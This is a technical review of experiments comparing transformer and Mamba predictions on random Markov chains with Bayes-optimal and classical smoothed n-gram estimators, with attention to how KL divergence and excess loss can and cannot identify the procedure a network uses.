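# Transformer predictions on Markov chains compared with smoothed n-gram estimators

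## Markov chains and count-based estimators

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probability of the next item depends only on the last few items. Researchers who study transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, often train small ones on sequences from Markov chains because there is a known formula for the best possible prediction at each step. They then compare the network's probabilities with those from the formula and from simpler rules that also work by counting. Close agreement suggests that the network has learned to count, or to do something that counting approximates well. It is harder to tell how much more the agreement shows, since two different procedures can give nearly the same probabilities on the sequences tested.

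Count-based estimators are much older than transformers. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) traces them to Andrei Markov. In 1913, he sorted 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* into vowels and consonants and computed how likely a vowel was, given the one or two letters before it. Claude Shannon applied the idea to English words in 1948. Speech-recognition groups at IBM and Carnegie Mellon took it up again in the 1970s, and most of the estimators below come from the decades of engineering that followed.

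### Chains, contexts and n-grams

The vocabulary V contains |V| tokens, which are the symbols that make up a sequence. In these experiments they can be as simple as A, B and C. In a Markov chain of order 1, the probabilities of the next token depend only on the current token. A transition matrix describes the chain completely. It has one row for each current token and one column for each possible next token, and every row sums to 1. If the row for A is 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, then A is followed on average by another A 60% of the time, by B 30% and by C 10%. Over a long run, each token's share of the sequence settles to a steady value, and these shares form the chain's stationary distribution. Even a perfect predictor has some loss at every step, because the next token is uncertain even when the whole matrix is known.

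In a chain of order k, the last k tokens matter. They form the context, u, and each context has its own transition row:

P(xₜ₊₁ = m | x₁, …, xₜ) = π(m | u), where u = (xₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, xₜ)

An order-k Markov chain over a vocabulary V has |V|^k contexts, each with its own row of next-token probabilities, so an order-3 chain on two tokens has eight rows. Tokens before the current context are irrelevant to the prediction if the row is known, but an estimator needs them because earlier visits to the same context are the only direct evidence about its row.

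An n-gram is a string of n consecutive tokens. To estimate an order-k chain, one counts (k+1)-grams, each consisting of a k-token context and the token that followed it. Order 1 therefore uses pairs (bigrams), and order 2 uses triples (trigrams). A unigram estimator counts single tokens and ignores the context. Language-modelling papers often call n the order of an n-gram model, but Chen and Goodman (1998) point out in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* that the same model is a Markov model of order n − 1. Here "order" always means the order of the chain.

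Classical n-gram language models take their counts from a large training corpus. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a bigram model estimates the probability that "blue" comes after "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" from how often "blue" followed "beautifully" in the corpus. In the transformer experiments, the counts come only from the prompt. The formulas are the same, but a prompt may hold a few dozen tokens while a corpus holds millions, so the treatment of small counts matters a great deal.

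### The random-chain experiment

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) gave an early definition of the task that most later work adopts or varies. One round of training goes as follows.

1. Draw a transition matrix at random, each row independently of the others.
2. Draw the first k tokens, then extend the sequence one token at a time, each time from the row that belongs to the current context.
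3. Feed the sequence to the transformer, which outputs at each position a probability for every possible next token. The loss at that position is −log of the probability it gave to the token that actually came.
4. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss, then start again with a new matrix.

The last step makes the task a test of in-context learning. Since every sequence follows its own chain, transition probabilities stored in the weights during one round (in-weights learning) do not help in the next, and the network has to estimate the chain from the prompt. The distribution from which the matrices are drawn stays the same across rounds, so the weights can store it. The derivation below shows where this distribution enters the best prediction.

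For the rows, experimenters nearly always use a Dirichlet distribution, the standard distribution over lists of probabilities. Its symmetric form has one parameter, α > 0, and a density proportional to

∏ₘ p(m)^(α − 1)

where p(m) is the probability the row assigns to token m. At α = 1 the density is constant, so all possible rows are equally likely. Smaller values favour lopsided rows that put most of the probability on one or two tokens, and larger values favour rows close to uniform.

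The published versions of the task differ in ways that matter when comparing results across papers. Edelman and colleagues work mainly with two or three tokens and draw the first token from the chain's stationary distribution. *From Markov to Laplace* (Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) uses the task chiefly to study Mamba, an architecture that competes with the transformer, and draws the first k tokens uniformly. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) also draws the first k tokens uniformly, and its main experiments use five tokens and order 2. It trains only on the prediction after the last token of the sequence, whereas the other two papers average the loss over all positions, including the early ones where the prompt holds almost no evidence about the chain.

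### The parts of a transformer

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The central device in a layer is attention. For the position it is processing, an attention head computes a score for every position up to and including that one. The score depends on the two vectors and, in most of the models discussed here, on the distance between them. A function called softmax then converts the scores s₁, …, sₜ into weights:

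wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₜ))

The weights wⱼ are positive and sum to 1. The head applies a linear map to the vectors at those positions and returns their average, weighted by wⱼ. Later positions get a score of minus infinity, and so a weight of zero, which prevents future tokens from affecting the prediction.

The size of the scores controls how selective the average is. Scores of 0, 0 and 2 give weights of about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. Multiplying the scores by five gives the last position more than 0.999 of the weight. Much of the later argument about what attention computes depends on how close a trained head comes to putting all its weight on one position.

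The network adds the head's output to the vector already at that position and passes the sum to the next layer, so a second layer can use the information from the first. Many transformers also apply a small feed-forward network (MLP) at each position, but Edelman and colleagues focus on two-layer attention-only models, which omit it. At the end, a linear map and usually one more softmax turn the vector at position t into probabilities for token t + 1.

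### From relative frequencies to posterior means

Write N(u, m) for the number of times token m has followed context u in the sequence so far, and N(u) for the sum of these counts over all m. The simplest estimate of the transition row is the relative frequency:

N(u, m) / N(u)

This is called the maximum-likelihood estimator because no other transition matrix makes the observed sequence more probable. Given the first k tokens, the probability of the rest of the sequence is a product with one factor π(m | u) for each time token m followed context u. Its logarithm is the sum of N(u, m) log π(m | u) over all contexts and tokens. Maximising this sum separately for each row of the matrix, with the row's entries constrained to add up to 1, gives the relative frequencies.

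For a context that has not occurred before, the ratio is 0/0. Kontoyiannis (2023), in *Context-Tree Weighting and Bayesian Context Trees*, notes that every row then fits the data equally well. The more common problem arises when the context has occurred but one of its possible continuations has not. Chen and Goodman illustrate it with a three-sentence training text in which the name "Cher" appears only at the end of a sentence. The bigram estimate for "read" after "Cher" is therefore zero, and so is the estimated probability of the ordinary sentence "Cher read a book". In the random-chain task, a row drawn from a Dirichlet distribution has no zeros, so a predicted zero is always wrong, and a single occurrence of that token makes the logarithmic loss infinite.

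Smoothing adjusts an estimator to move probability towards unseen continuations. The oldest method adds 1 to the count of every continuation, which Jurafsky and Martin trace to Laplace's law of succession of 1812. Adding a constant α instead of 1 gives the add-α estimator. The choice of α seems arbitrary if the only aim is to remove zeros, but a Dirichlet prior determines its value.

Consider a single row p. Before any data, its density is proportional to ∏ₘ p(m)^(α − 1). The probability of the observed continuations of u, given the row, is ∏ₘ p(m)^N(u, m). By Bayes' rule the density after the data is proportional to the product of the two:

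∏ₘ p(m)^(N(u, m) + α − 1)

This is a Dirichlet density again, with N(u, m) + α in place of α. Statisticians call a prior with this property conjugate, and it is the reason the task has an exact solution: updating on the prompt amounts to adding counts to parameters. The mean of a Dirichlet distribution is each parameter divided by their total, so the posterior mean of the transition probability is

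(N(u, m) + α) / (N(u) + α|V|)

The other rows drop out of the calculation because they are independent of this one under the prior and the likelihood splits into a separate factor for each context. Observations that follow a different context therefore provide no information about this row.

The posterior mean is the prediction with the lowest expected loss. For a fixed prompt, suppose a predictor outputs probabilities q(m). Its loss, averaged over the posterior distribution of the row, is −Σ r(m) log q(m), where r(m) is the posterior mean. By Gibbs' inequality, this sum is smallest when q equals r. Bondaschi and colleagues likewise note that the training loss reaches its minimum when the model's output matches the posterior mean at every position. The add-α estimator with the α of the prior is therefore Bayes-optimal, meaning that no predictor has a lower expected loss on chains from that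 prior. When rows are drawn uniformly, α = 1 and Laplace's rule is optimal.

The formula is slightly inexact for the task Edelman and colleagues use. They draw the first token from the stationary distribution, which depends on the whole transition matrix, so that token carries a little information about the matrix that the counts omit. They note that the difference becomes negligible as the sequence grows. The formula is exact at every sequence length when the opening tokens are drawn uniformly, as in the other two papers.

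A small example shows how far the estimators can differ. Suppose a Markov chain on the tokens A, B and C has reached a token that was followed earlier in the sequence by A three times, by B once and never by C.

| Estimator | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Laplace (α = 1) | 4/7 ≈ 0.571 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 |
| Krichevsky–Trofimov (α = 1/2) | 0.636 | 0.273 | 0.091 |

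The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, familiar from data compression, is the posterior mean when the rows have a Dirichlet prior with α = 1/2, the prior that Kontoyiannis uses. It stays closer to the raw frequencies than Laplace's rule does. If the next token is A, maximum likelihood has the lowest loss, at 0.29 nats (units of natural logarithm), compared with 0.45 for Krichevsky–Trofimov and 0.56 for Laplace. If the next token is C, the loss is 1.95 nats for Laplace, 2.40 for Krichevsky–Trofimov, and infinite for maximum likelihood.

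Under the uniform prior, averaging over these outcomes with the Laplace probabilities gives an expected loss of 0.956 nats for Laplace and 0.972 for Krichevsky–Trofimov, so using the wrong constant raises the expected loss by about 0.016 nats. This difference is a KL divergence, the usual measure of distance between two sets of predictions, and it is small even though the two estimators put visibly different probabilities on C. If the rows had come from the α = 1/2 prior, the ranking would be reversed.

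The add-α estimate is a weighted average of the relative frequency, with weight N(u) / (N(u) + α|V|), and the uniform distribution, with the remaining weight. In the example, Laplace's rule gives 4/7 of the weight to the relative frequency and 3/7 to the uniform distribution. With a hundred times as many observations in the same proportions (300, 100 and 0), the uniform distribution's weight falls to 3/403, and Laplace's rule gives 0.747, 0.251 and 0.002. At these counts, all the estimators in the table give nearly the same probabilities. A network that matches one of them late in a long sequence therefore matches the others almost as well, so evidence about which smoothing constant it uses, if any, has to come from contexts that have occurred only a few times before.

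### Longer contexts, fewer counts

Each increase of one in the chain's order multiplies the number of rows to estimate by |V|, while the sequence stays the same length. Kontoyiannis gives the example of an order-5 chain on four letters, which has 1,024 contexts and over 3,000 free parameters. Data are scarce even for much smaller chains. With five tokens and order 2, the main setting of D'Angelo and colleagues, there are 25 contexts, and a sequence of 64 tokens contains 62 transitions, or about two and a half per context if the chain visits them evenly. At order 3 there would be 125 contexts and 61 transitions, so the current context would often not have appeared before.

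Add-α smoothing still gives a prediction in that situation, the uniform distribution. This is the best possible prediction if the rows are independent draws from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, but it is a poor one for natural language. Jurafsky and Martin apply Laplace's rule to 9,332 sentences of queries about restaurants in Berkeley, with a vocabulary of 1,446 words. The word "want" occurs 927 times, and "to" follows it 608 times, a relative frequency of 0.66. Adding one to each count adds 1,446 imaginary observations to the 927 real ones and lowers the estimate to 0.26. Laplace's rule is optimal for random three-token chains, but it badly distorts this well-supported estimate because the rows of a real language look nothing like uniform draws over a large vocabulary. How good a smoothing rule is depends on the source, so any comparison between a transformer and "the" optimal estimator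 assumes a particular prior.

Contexts in language also resemble each other, so a word that is common everywhere is a reasonable guess after a rare context. In an earlier and shorter paper, also titled *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, Chen and Goodman give the example of "burnish the" and "burnish thou". If neither pair is in the training text, additive smoothing gives them the same probability, even though "the" is much more common than "thou". The classical remedies all use estimates from shorter contexts. Below, u′ denotes the context u without its oldest token.

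Interpolation, which Jelinek and Mercer introduced in 1980, mixes the estimates for all context lengths:

P(m | u) = λ(u) · N(u, m)/N(u) + (1 − λ(u)) · P(m | u′)

The term P(m | u′) is also such a mixture, and the recursion ends at the unigram frequencies or the uniform distribution. In the three-token example, if A, B and C make up 40, 30 and 30 per cent of the sequence and λ = 0.8, the bigram frequencies 0.75, 0.25 and 0 become 0.68, 0.26 and 0.06. Engineers fit the weights on held-out text, because fitting them on the text that supplied the counts would always give λ = 1, as a text's own frequencies fit it best. They also let λ grow with the number of times the context has occurred, so that short contexts get substantial weight only where long ones are rare.

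Chen and Goodman quote a closely related form from MacKay and Peto, who reached it by Bayesian reasoning:

(N(u, m) + a · P(m | u′)) / (N(u) + a)

The constant a is a number of imaginary observations, distributed according to the shorter context's estimate. If that estimate is uniform and a = α|V|, this is the add-α estimator again. The two formulas differ in where the imaginary observations come from, which is the main choice a predictor of Markov chains has to make. They should be uniform when the rows are independent, since counts from other contexts then only add noise, but shorter contexts provide useful evidence when the rows are related. D'Angelo and colleagues train on chains of both kinds and argue that attention can produce a Jelinek–Mercer-type mixture by giving partial weight to partially matching contexts.

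Back-off uses one context length at a time. Katz's version of 1987 keeps the long context whenever the full n-gram has occurred, and otherwise moves to the shorter one:

P(m | u) = d(N(u, m)) / N(u) if N(u, m) > 0

P(m | u) = c(u) · P(m | u′) otherwise

Here d(r) is a discounted count, slightly smaller than r, and c(u) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Without the discount, C would get no probability in the three-token example, because the raw frequencies of A and B already add up to 1. Katz took the discount from the Good–Turing formula, d(r) = (r + 1) · n(r + 1)/n(r), where n(r) is the number of different n-grams that occur exactly r times. Goodman (2001) explains in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* that this gives unseen n-grams a total probability equal to the proportion of observations that are n-grams seen only once.

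Kneser–Ney smoothing changes what the shorter context contributes. Goodman's example is "Francisco", a frequent word that occurs almost only after "San". Its unigram frequency is high, so both interpolation and Katz back-off give it a sizeable probability after an unrelated word such as "on". Kneser–Ney replaces the frequency of a token by the number of different tokens that have come before it. For a bigram model, with T(m) for that number, the interpolated version is

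P(m | u) = max(N(u, m) − D, 0)/N(u) + λ(u) · T(m)/Σ T(m′)

The sum runs over the vocabulary, D is a fixed discount chosen on held-out text, and λ(u) again makes the probabilities sum to 1. The interpolated form tends to do better than the corresponding back-off rule because, as Goodman notes, a count of one or two is unreliable, and back-off ignores the shorter context whenever the count is above zero. In Chen and Goodman's 1998 experiments, a variant with several discounts consistently outperformed every other method they tried, and it became the standard baseline for n-gram models of text.

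Kneser–Ney's advantage comes from words like "Francisco", which follow few distinct words, and it does not carry over to small random chains. In a long enough sequence from a three-token chain, every token has followed all three tokens, so T(m) is 3 for each of them and the lower-order term is uniform. With D = 1/2, the counts 3, 1 and 0 then give 0.708, 0.208 and 0.083. These estimates are reasonable, but for independent Dirichlet rows the posterior mean, which adds a constant to each count instead of subtracting a discount, has lower expected loss. All of these methods also take the longest useful context as given. When the relevant length is unknown or varies from place to place, the exact Bayesian answer is an average over many possible context structures, which context-tree weighting can compute.

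## What a small distance between predictions can show

Most comparisons between a transformer and these estimators use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For two distributions p and q over the vocabulary, the divergence from p to q is

D(p ‖ q) = Σₘ p(m) log(p(m) / q(m))

This divergence is the average extra log loss from predicting with q when the tokens follow p. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and infinite if q gives no probability to a token that can occur under p. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits instead of nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits. The order of p and q matters. With the counts 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier example, the divergence is infinite if p is the Laplace estimate and q is the maximum likelihood estimate, but 0.17 nats if they are swapped.

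### Distance to the truth and distance to an estimator

Papers on this task report two different quantities as KL divergence. One is the divergence from the true transition row of the current context to the model's output. Its average over chains and prompts is the model's regret, the expected extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the transition probabilities. Feder and Urbanke (2026) define regret this way in *Learning Source Structure*. The other quantity compares the model's output with an estimator's output on the same prompt and is calculated without the true row.

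D'Angelo and colleagues measure the distance to the true row. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, measure the distance to frequencies counted in the prompt. Edelman and colleagues plot the divergence from the truth on one graph and the divergence between the model and each candidate strategy on another.

Regret measures how well a model predicts. Even the best possible predictor has some regret on a finite prompt, so a model's regret is hard to interpret without the regret of explicit estimators on the same prompts. Two predictors can also have equal regret but make different predictions. If the true row is (0.5, 0.5), predictors that output (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) both have a regret of 0.020 nats, but the divergence between them is 0.081 nats.

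Bondaschi and colleagues use three measures. They plot the model's probabilities against the optimal estimator's along a single test sequence, they report the L1 deviation (the sum of the absolute differences in probability) over random sequences, and they compare architectures by the absolute difference between the model's loss and the optimal estimator's loss. For their task, this difference in loss is an average KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, although it may look like weaker evidence because it is computed from two average losses.

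### Excess loss as a divergence

Let B be the Bayes-optimal predictor and Q the trained model, and fix a prompt x that ends in context u. For a particular chain with transition row π(m | u), the model's expected extra loss over B on the next token is

Σₘ π(m | u) log(B(m | x) / Q(m | x))

The true row appears only as a set of weights. Averaging over all the chains that could have produced this prompt, each with its posterior probability, replaces those weights with the posterior mean, which is B(m | x). The sum becomes D(B ‖ Q), and a further average over prompts gives

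expected loss of Q − expected loss of B = average of D(B(· | x) ‖ Q(· | x))

The left side also equals the difference between the two regrets, because the loss of a predictor that knows the chain cancels. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) states a general form of the result. For a network trained on datasets from any prior, the training loss equals the expected divergence from the Bayesian prediction to the network's output, plus a constant.

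On chains from the training prior, if the model's loss is close to the optimum, its predictions are close to the optimal ones on average. By Pinsker's inequality, the L1 deviation is at most √(2D). An excess loss of 0.01 nats therefore allows an average L1 deviation of up to 0.14, which for two tokens is 7 percentage points on each. The identity holds only if B is exactly Bayes-optimal. If the reference uses raw counts or unigram frequencies, a model can match its loss and still make quite different predictions.

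The averaging step also needs chains from the training prior. Experimenters sometimes hold part of the source fixed instead, to see how a model does on one kind of chain. The next token then follows the fixed row and no longer the posterior mean, and the excess loss becomes

D(π ‖ Q) − D(π ‖ B)

averaged over prompts, which can be negative. Suppose the training rows for a two-token chain are uniform draws, so that Laplace's rule is optimal, and a model adds 2 to each count where Laplace's rule adds 1. Suppose also that every row in the test is (0.5, 0.5). After counts of 3 and 1, the model outputs (0.625, 0.375) and has a regret of 0.032 nats. Laplace's rule outputs (0.667, 0.333) and has a regret of 0.059. The model beats the Bayes-optimal predictor by 0.027 nats, although for prompts with the same counts under the full prior it would lose by 0.004. The optimal predictor hedges against lopsided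 rows, and this test contains none.

Feder and Urbanke, who run tests of both kinds, point out that the gap can be negative when they fix the parameters. A gap of zero in such a test is not evidence that the two predictions agree, because better predictions on some prompts can offset worse ones on others. The divergence between the two outputs still measures how far apart they are, so one has to compute it directly and report it beside the loss.

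### When two estimators can be told apart

The estimators converge as the counts grow, and the KL divergence gives the rate. After counts of 3 and 1 in a two-token chain, Laplace's rule gives 2/3 and 1/3, maximum likelihood 3/4 and 1/4, and the divergence from the former to the latter is

(2/3) log((2/3) / (3/4)) + (1/3) log((1/3) / (1/4)) ≈ 0.017 nats

With ten times as many observations in the same proportions, 30 and 10, the two rules assign probabilities of 0.738 and 0.750 to the more common token. The divergence falls to about 0.0004 nats.

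When a context has been followed by one token 30 times and the other 10 times, the predictions from Laplace's rule and from raw counts are on average much further from the truth than from each other. *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap* (Han, Jana and Wu, 2021) cites the classical result for N independent draws from one distribution over |V| tokens: for large N, the lowest worst-case regret that any estimator can achieve is about (|V| − 1)/(2N). The tokens that follow a given context are independent draws from its row of the transition matrix, so with two tokens and N = 40 this is 1/(2N) = 0.0125 nats. For Laplace's rule, the exact average regret under a uniform prior, given these counts, is 0.0117 nats. Using raw counts instead would raise it by about 3 per cent, which is too little to see on most plots.

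For large N, the divergence between two add-α estimators with constants α and α′ is approximately

(α − α′)² / (2N²) · (Σₘ 1/p(m) − |V|²)

where p(m) is the relative frequency of token m after the context, and α = 0 stands for raw counts. The difference between smoothing rules therefore shrinks as 1/N², while regret shrinks as 1/N. The bracket is zero for a uniform row, because adding a constant to equal counts changes nothing, and it is large when some token is rare. Lopsided rows after a few visits are the most informative place to look.

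The formula assumes that every transition has positive probability. If a chain never moves from A to C, an add-α estimator still assigns C some probability after A. With three tokens, Laplace's rule gives C a probability of 1/43 after forty visits to A, which adds about 0.024 nats to the loss per prediction. This excess loss shrinks only as 1/N, the same rate as regret, so sources with impossible transitions can still distinguish the rules on much longer prompts.

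Researchers can compute the divergence directly from the model's probabilities, without drawing a next token, so sampling noise is a smaller obstacle than the trained network's failure to match any formula exactly. Feder and Urbanke report that their largest models, on harder sources, fall short of the optimum by less than 0.01 bits, or 0.007 nats. An error of that size is nearly twenty times the divergence between Laplace's rule and raw counts at forty visits, and it could make either look like the better match.

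The same limit appears if one tries to recover the smoothing constant from the output. In a two-token chain where token A has followed the context a times out of N, a model that adds α to each count gives A the probability p = (a + α)/(N + 2α). Solving for the constant gives

α = (a − pN) / (2p − 1)

Under additive smoothing, an output of 0.700 after counts of 3 and 1 implies α = 0.5, the Krichevsky–Trofimov value. If the network's probability is off by half a percentage point, the inferred α moves by about 0.06. After counts of 30 and 10, the same error moves it by about 0.4, nearly the whole difference between the Krichevsky–Trofimov value and Laplace's α = 1. A good test of additive smoothing would compute α for many pairs of small counts and check that it is the same for all of them. A network that smooths differently, for instance by mixing in shorter contexts, would generally give an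 α that varies between prompts.

A long prompt usually contains many visits to each context, but not always. Han and colleagues show that for a fixed vocabulary the worst-case regret falls as 1/n in the sequence length n only when the chain's spectral gap stays away from zero. The spectral gap is computed from the eigenvalues of the transition matrix, and it is small when the starting state affects the chain's later states for a long time. Without that condition, the lowest achievable worst-case regret for a vocabulary of three or more tokens is of order (|V|²/n) log(n/|V|²). Their proof uses chains that can stay in one state for much of the sequence before moving to the others, so even a long prompt can give the predictor little data about the later contexts. Comparisons should therefore group predictions by how often the current context has occurred, N(u), as well as by position.

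Deora and colleagues compare predictions with unsmoothed frequencies because smoothing becomes negligible when the prompt is long. This is reasonable for their question, which is what order of statistics a model uses, but a match on long prompts doesn't show which smoothing rule the model uses. The main setting of D'Angelo and colleagues has about two and a half visits per context, so it is far more informative about smoothing.

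### From matching outputs to a procedure

Most published divergences are averages over prompts, and often over positions too, which can hide a large disagreement in a few places. In a 200-token sequence from a two-token chain, the current token is new at only two positions. Suppose a model outputs (0.9, 0.1) instead of the correct (0.5, 0.5) at those two positions and follows Laplace's rule everywhere else. The divergence is 0.51 nats at each of the two positions but only 0.005 averaged over the sequence, which would look like an excellent match even though the model is badly wrong about every context it has not seen. An average of exactly zero would exclude such cases, since every prompt has positive probability under a Dirichlet prior, but trained networks do not reach zero. Reporting the divergence separately for N(u) = 0, 1, 2 and so on, along with the worst cases, would reveal these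 errors.

The closest of the estimators that researchers choose to compare with a model may not be the one the model computes. Suppose a model follows the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule exactly, but researchers compare it only with Laplace's rule and maximum likelihood. After counts of 3 and 1, the divergence between the model and Laplace's rule is 0.003 nats, and between the model and maximum likelihood it is 0.006 nats. Laplace's rule is closer, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model adds 1 to each count, because it adds 1/2.

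Two reference predictors can also be too close to each other to tell which one the model matches. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, train on a limited set of ten-token chains and compare the model with four Bayesian predictors. Each predictor uses either single-token or pair statistics, and is given either the training chains or only the prior. When the training set is large, the model appears close to both single-token predictors, which the researchers attribute to both predictors being near the uniform distribution. Publishing the divergences between the reference predictors would let readers see when this happens.

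Fitting a combination of estimators is another way to address the problem of having only a short list of candidates. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes transformers with a weighted mixture of a memorising and a generalising predictor, and fits three free parameters to the networks' outputs. On linear regression tasks, the mixture explains the outputs with a mean R² of 0.97. A model partway between two strategies is hard to describe without such a mixture. Free parameters make a close fit easier to obtain, so a close fit is stronger evidence on training conditions that were not used to fit them.

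Even a perfect match on every prompt would not show how a transformer computes its predictions, because different computations can produce the same outputs. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) construct two networks, one with feedback connections and one without, whose output probabilities at a chosen delay are identical for every input. No number of input–output trials at that delay can distinguish them, but recording from a single internal unit gives expected odds of 20 to 1 for one network over the other after about 17 trials. Networks that were not designed to match can also behave alike but differ internally. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a binary sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of hidden units that carried the answer had two members in ten of the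 networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

On Markov chains, a transformer may be able to make near-optimal predictions in more than one way. D'Angelo and colleagues describe two ways for attention to smooth its counts, and both come close to the Bayes-optimal loss. Gibson and colleagues use a simplified model to argue that the circuit for retrieving memorised chains could also produce optimal predictions on new ones, as an alternative to the statistical induction head. Feder and Urbanke, whose networks come close to the optimum on several kinds of source, write, "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation."

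Claims about how a network computes its predictions therefore need measurements inside the network. Attention weights are the easiest to read, and they show whether a head attends to the positions that a counting procedure would need. Interventions test whether the network depends on the connections that the weights suggest it uses. Gibson and colleagues take one connection between components at a time, replace the vector it carries with its average over many prompts, and compute the KL divergence between the original and altered outputs. If a network counts pairs by first copying each token's predecessor, doing this to the connection that carries the predecessor should change its predictions substantially.

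Internal evidence can also be ambiguous. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a small network that computes XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Of 56 candidate logic formulas, four map validly onto the same network. An intervention is most useful when rival explanations predict different results for it. For smoothing, one could alter the part of the network that supposedly supplies the added constant and check whether the predictions move towards raw counts by the amount the smoothing formula gives, especially in contexts that have occurred only a few times before.

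## Final predictions on fixed-order chains

When every training sequence comes from a new random chain of the same order, a small two-layer transformer ends training close to the Bayes-optimal predictor, but a one-layer transformer does not. Edelman and colleagues first reported this result. They trained two-layer attention-only networks with 16-dimensional vectors on 100-token sequences from order-1 chains, which had two or three tokens and transition-matrix rows drawn uniformly. They compared the networks' output with three strategies: uniform guessing, single-token frequencies, and Laplace's rule applied to bigram counts. The networks stayed near the single-token strategy for a long stretch of training and finished closest to the bigram strategy.

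One-layer networks never learned more than the single-token strategy. Edelman and colleagues tried them with and without MLPs, with absolute and relative position encodings, and with eight times as much training, and saw no notable improvement. To estimate what follows B, a head has to select the tokens that came right after an earlier B. A head in the first layer can't do this, because the vector at each position describes only that position's own token. It can only count tokens and favour recent ones. In a two-layer network, the first layer can add each token's predecessor to that token's vector, and the second can then select tokens by predecessor.

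Because these chains start from their stationary distribution, the bigram rule is only approximately optimal, and its error is largest at the start of the sequence. A token with a large stationary probability tends to follow itself often, so seeing a token first is weak evidence that it will repeat. With a two-token vocabulary, the exact posterior probability that the first token repeats is 0.59, whereas the bigram rule gives 0.5, which raises the expected log loss by 0.017 nats. Edelman and colleagues measure outputs only at the last token, where this error no longer matters.

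### What the last token shows about smoothing

By the end of a 100-token sequence, a balanced two-token chain has visited each context about 50 times. For a uniformly drawn row seen 50 times, the average regret is 0.0094 nats for Laplace's rule and 0.0097 for the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, a difference too small to see on a training curve.

Raw counts do worse, because in about 4% of such cases one of the two tokens has never followed the context, which makes their expected loss infinite. Adding 0.01 to each count, which is nearly the same as using raw counts, gives a regret of about 0.013 nats. A precise enough measurement of the loss at this length could therefore distinguish Laplace's rule from nearly raw counts, though not from the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule. Edelman and colleagues present their results as curves, and Laplace's rule is the only bigram estimator among their reference strategies.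 Their results are good evidence on whether the network uses pairs or single tokens, but they do little to identify the constant it adds to each count.

We might also expect an imperfect match from an attention-only network. Edelman and colleagues give a set of weights with which the second layer outputs the relative frequencies of the tokens that followed the current one. The final softmax would turn these into the right probabilities only if it received their logarithms, but the network can apply only a linear map before the softmax. They note that a linear approximation gets close to the optimal loss in practice. For two tokens with uniformly drawn rows, the best linear approximation adds about 0.005 nats to the loss even if the relative frequencies equal the true row exactly, and it never gives a token a probability above 0.93. A network built this way would have nearly optimal loss but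 would underestimate the likelier token's probability in every very lopsided row. Trained attention may do better, since it need not follow the construction exactly, but the average loss alone would not show whether it does.

### Second-order chains

For order 2, Edelman and colleagues used three heads per layer and sequences of 200 tokens. The final loss was again close to the optimum, and the trigram strategy was the nearest reference. Networks with one head per layer did no better than the bigram rule.

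A likely explanation is that matching an order-2 context requires two earlier tokens at each position, and the simplest way to supply them is to use one head for each. Edelman and colleagues leave the question open. They report results only for one head and three heads, so their experiment does not show whether two would be enough, or that one is too few in every architecture. Ekbote and colleagues have since proved that two-layer transformers can represent the required counting at any order, but their proof does not show that training will find suitable weights.

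The longer sequences do not make the smoothing constant easier to identify. At order 2, a 200-token sequence visits each context about 50 times on average with a vocabulary of two tokens, and about 22 times with three. Edelman and colleagues also found that their order-1 results extend to vocabularies of more than three tokens. There they needed 200-token sequences to make the gap between the single-token and bigram strategies large enough to see the network move from one to the other.

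### Mamba and transformers on two tokens

Bondaschi and colleagues compare transformers with Mamba, a recurrent model. Mamba carries a fixed-size state from one token to the next and updates it each time, whereas a transformer looks back over all earlier tokens. Before each update, a convolution combines the vectors of the last w tokens, where w is the window size.

The main experiments use two tokens and uniformly drawn transition-matrix rows, and the target is the add-α estimator (they write the constant as β). They searched over sequence lengths of 128 to 512 tokens for Mamba and up to 1,024 for transformers, and trained for 10,000 steps. Their transformer follows GPT-2, with one attention head per layer and an MLP, whereas Edelman and colleagues used attention-only networks.

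| Model | Match with the add-α estimator |
|---|---|
| Transformer, one layer | No |
| Transformer, two layers | Yes, but less closely than Mamba |
| Transformer, one layer, convolution added | Yes |
| Mamba, one layer | Yes, at orders 1 to 4 |
| Mamba, one layer, convolution removed | No |
| Mamba, two layers, convolution removed | Yes |
| Simplified Mamba, one layer, convolution kept but gating and nonlinearities removed | Yes |

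Mamba's loss was closer to the optimum than the transformer's at every order tested, and adding layers to Mamba did not improve its loss much. A transformer with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, performed about as well as an ordinary one. One-layer Mamba also stayed close to the optimal loss on order-1 chains with larger vocabularies.

The table suggests that depth matters here mainly because it lets the model combine neighbouring tokens. A convolution does that within one layer, and without it both architectures need a second layer. Increasing the width does not remove that need. One-layer Mamba without convolution ended 0.113 nats above the optimal loss at width 10, 0.158 at width 100 and 0.140 at width 1,000, with spreads of 0.03 to 0.07. On long sequences from such chains, the loss of a predictor that uses only the true single-token frequencies is about 0.08 nats higher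 than that of one that uses the true transition matrix, and the loss of uniform guessing is about 0.21 nats higher. The average gap for one-layer Mamba without convolution is therefore larger at every width than the gap for the single-token predictor.

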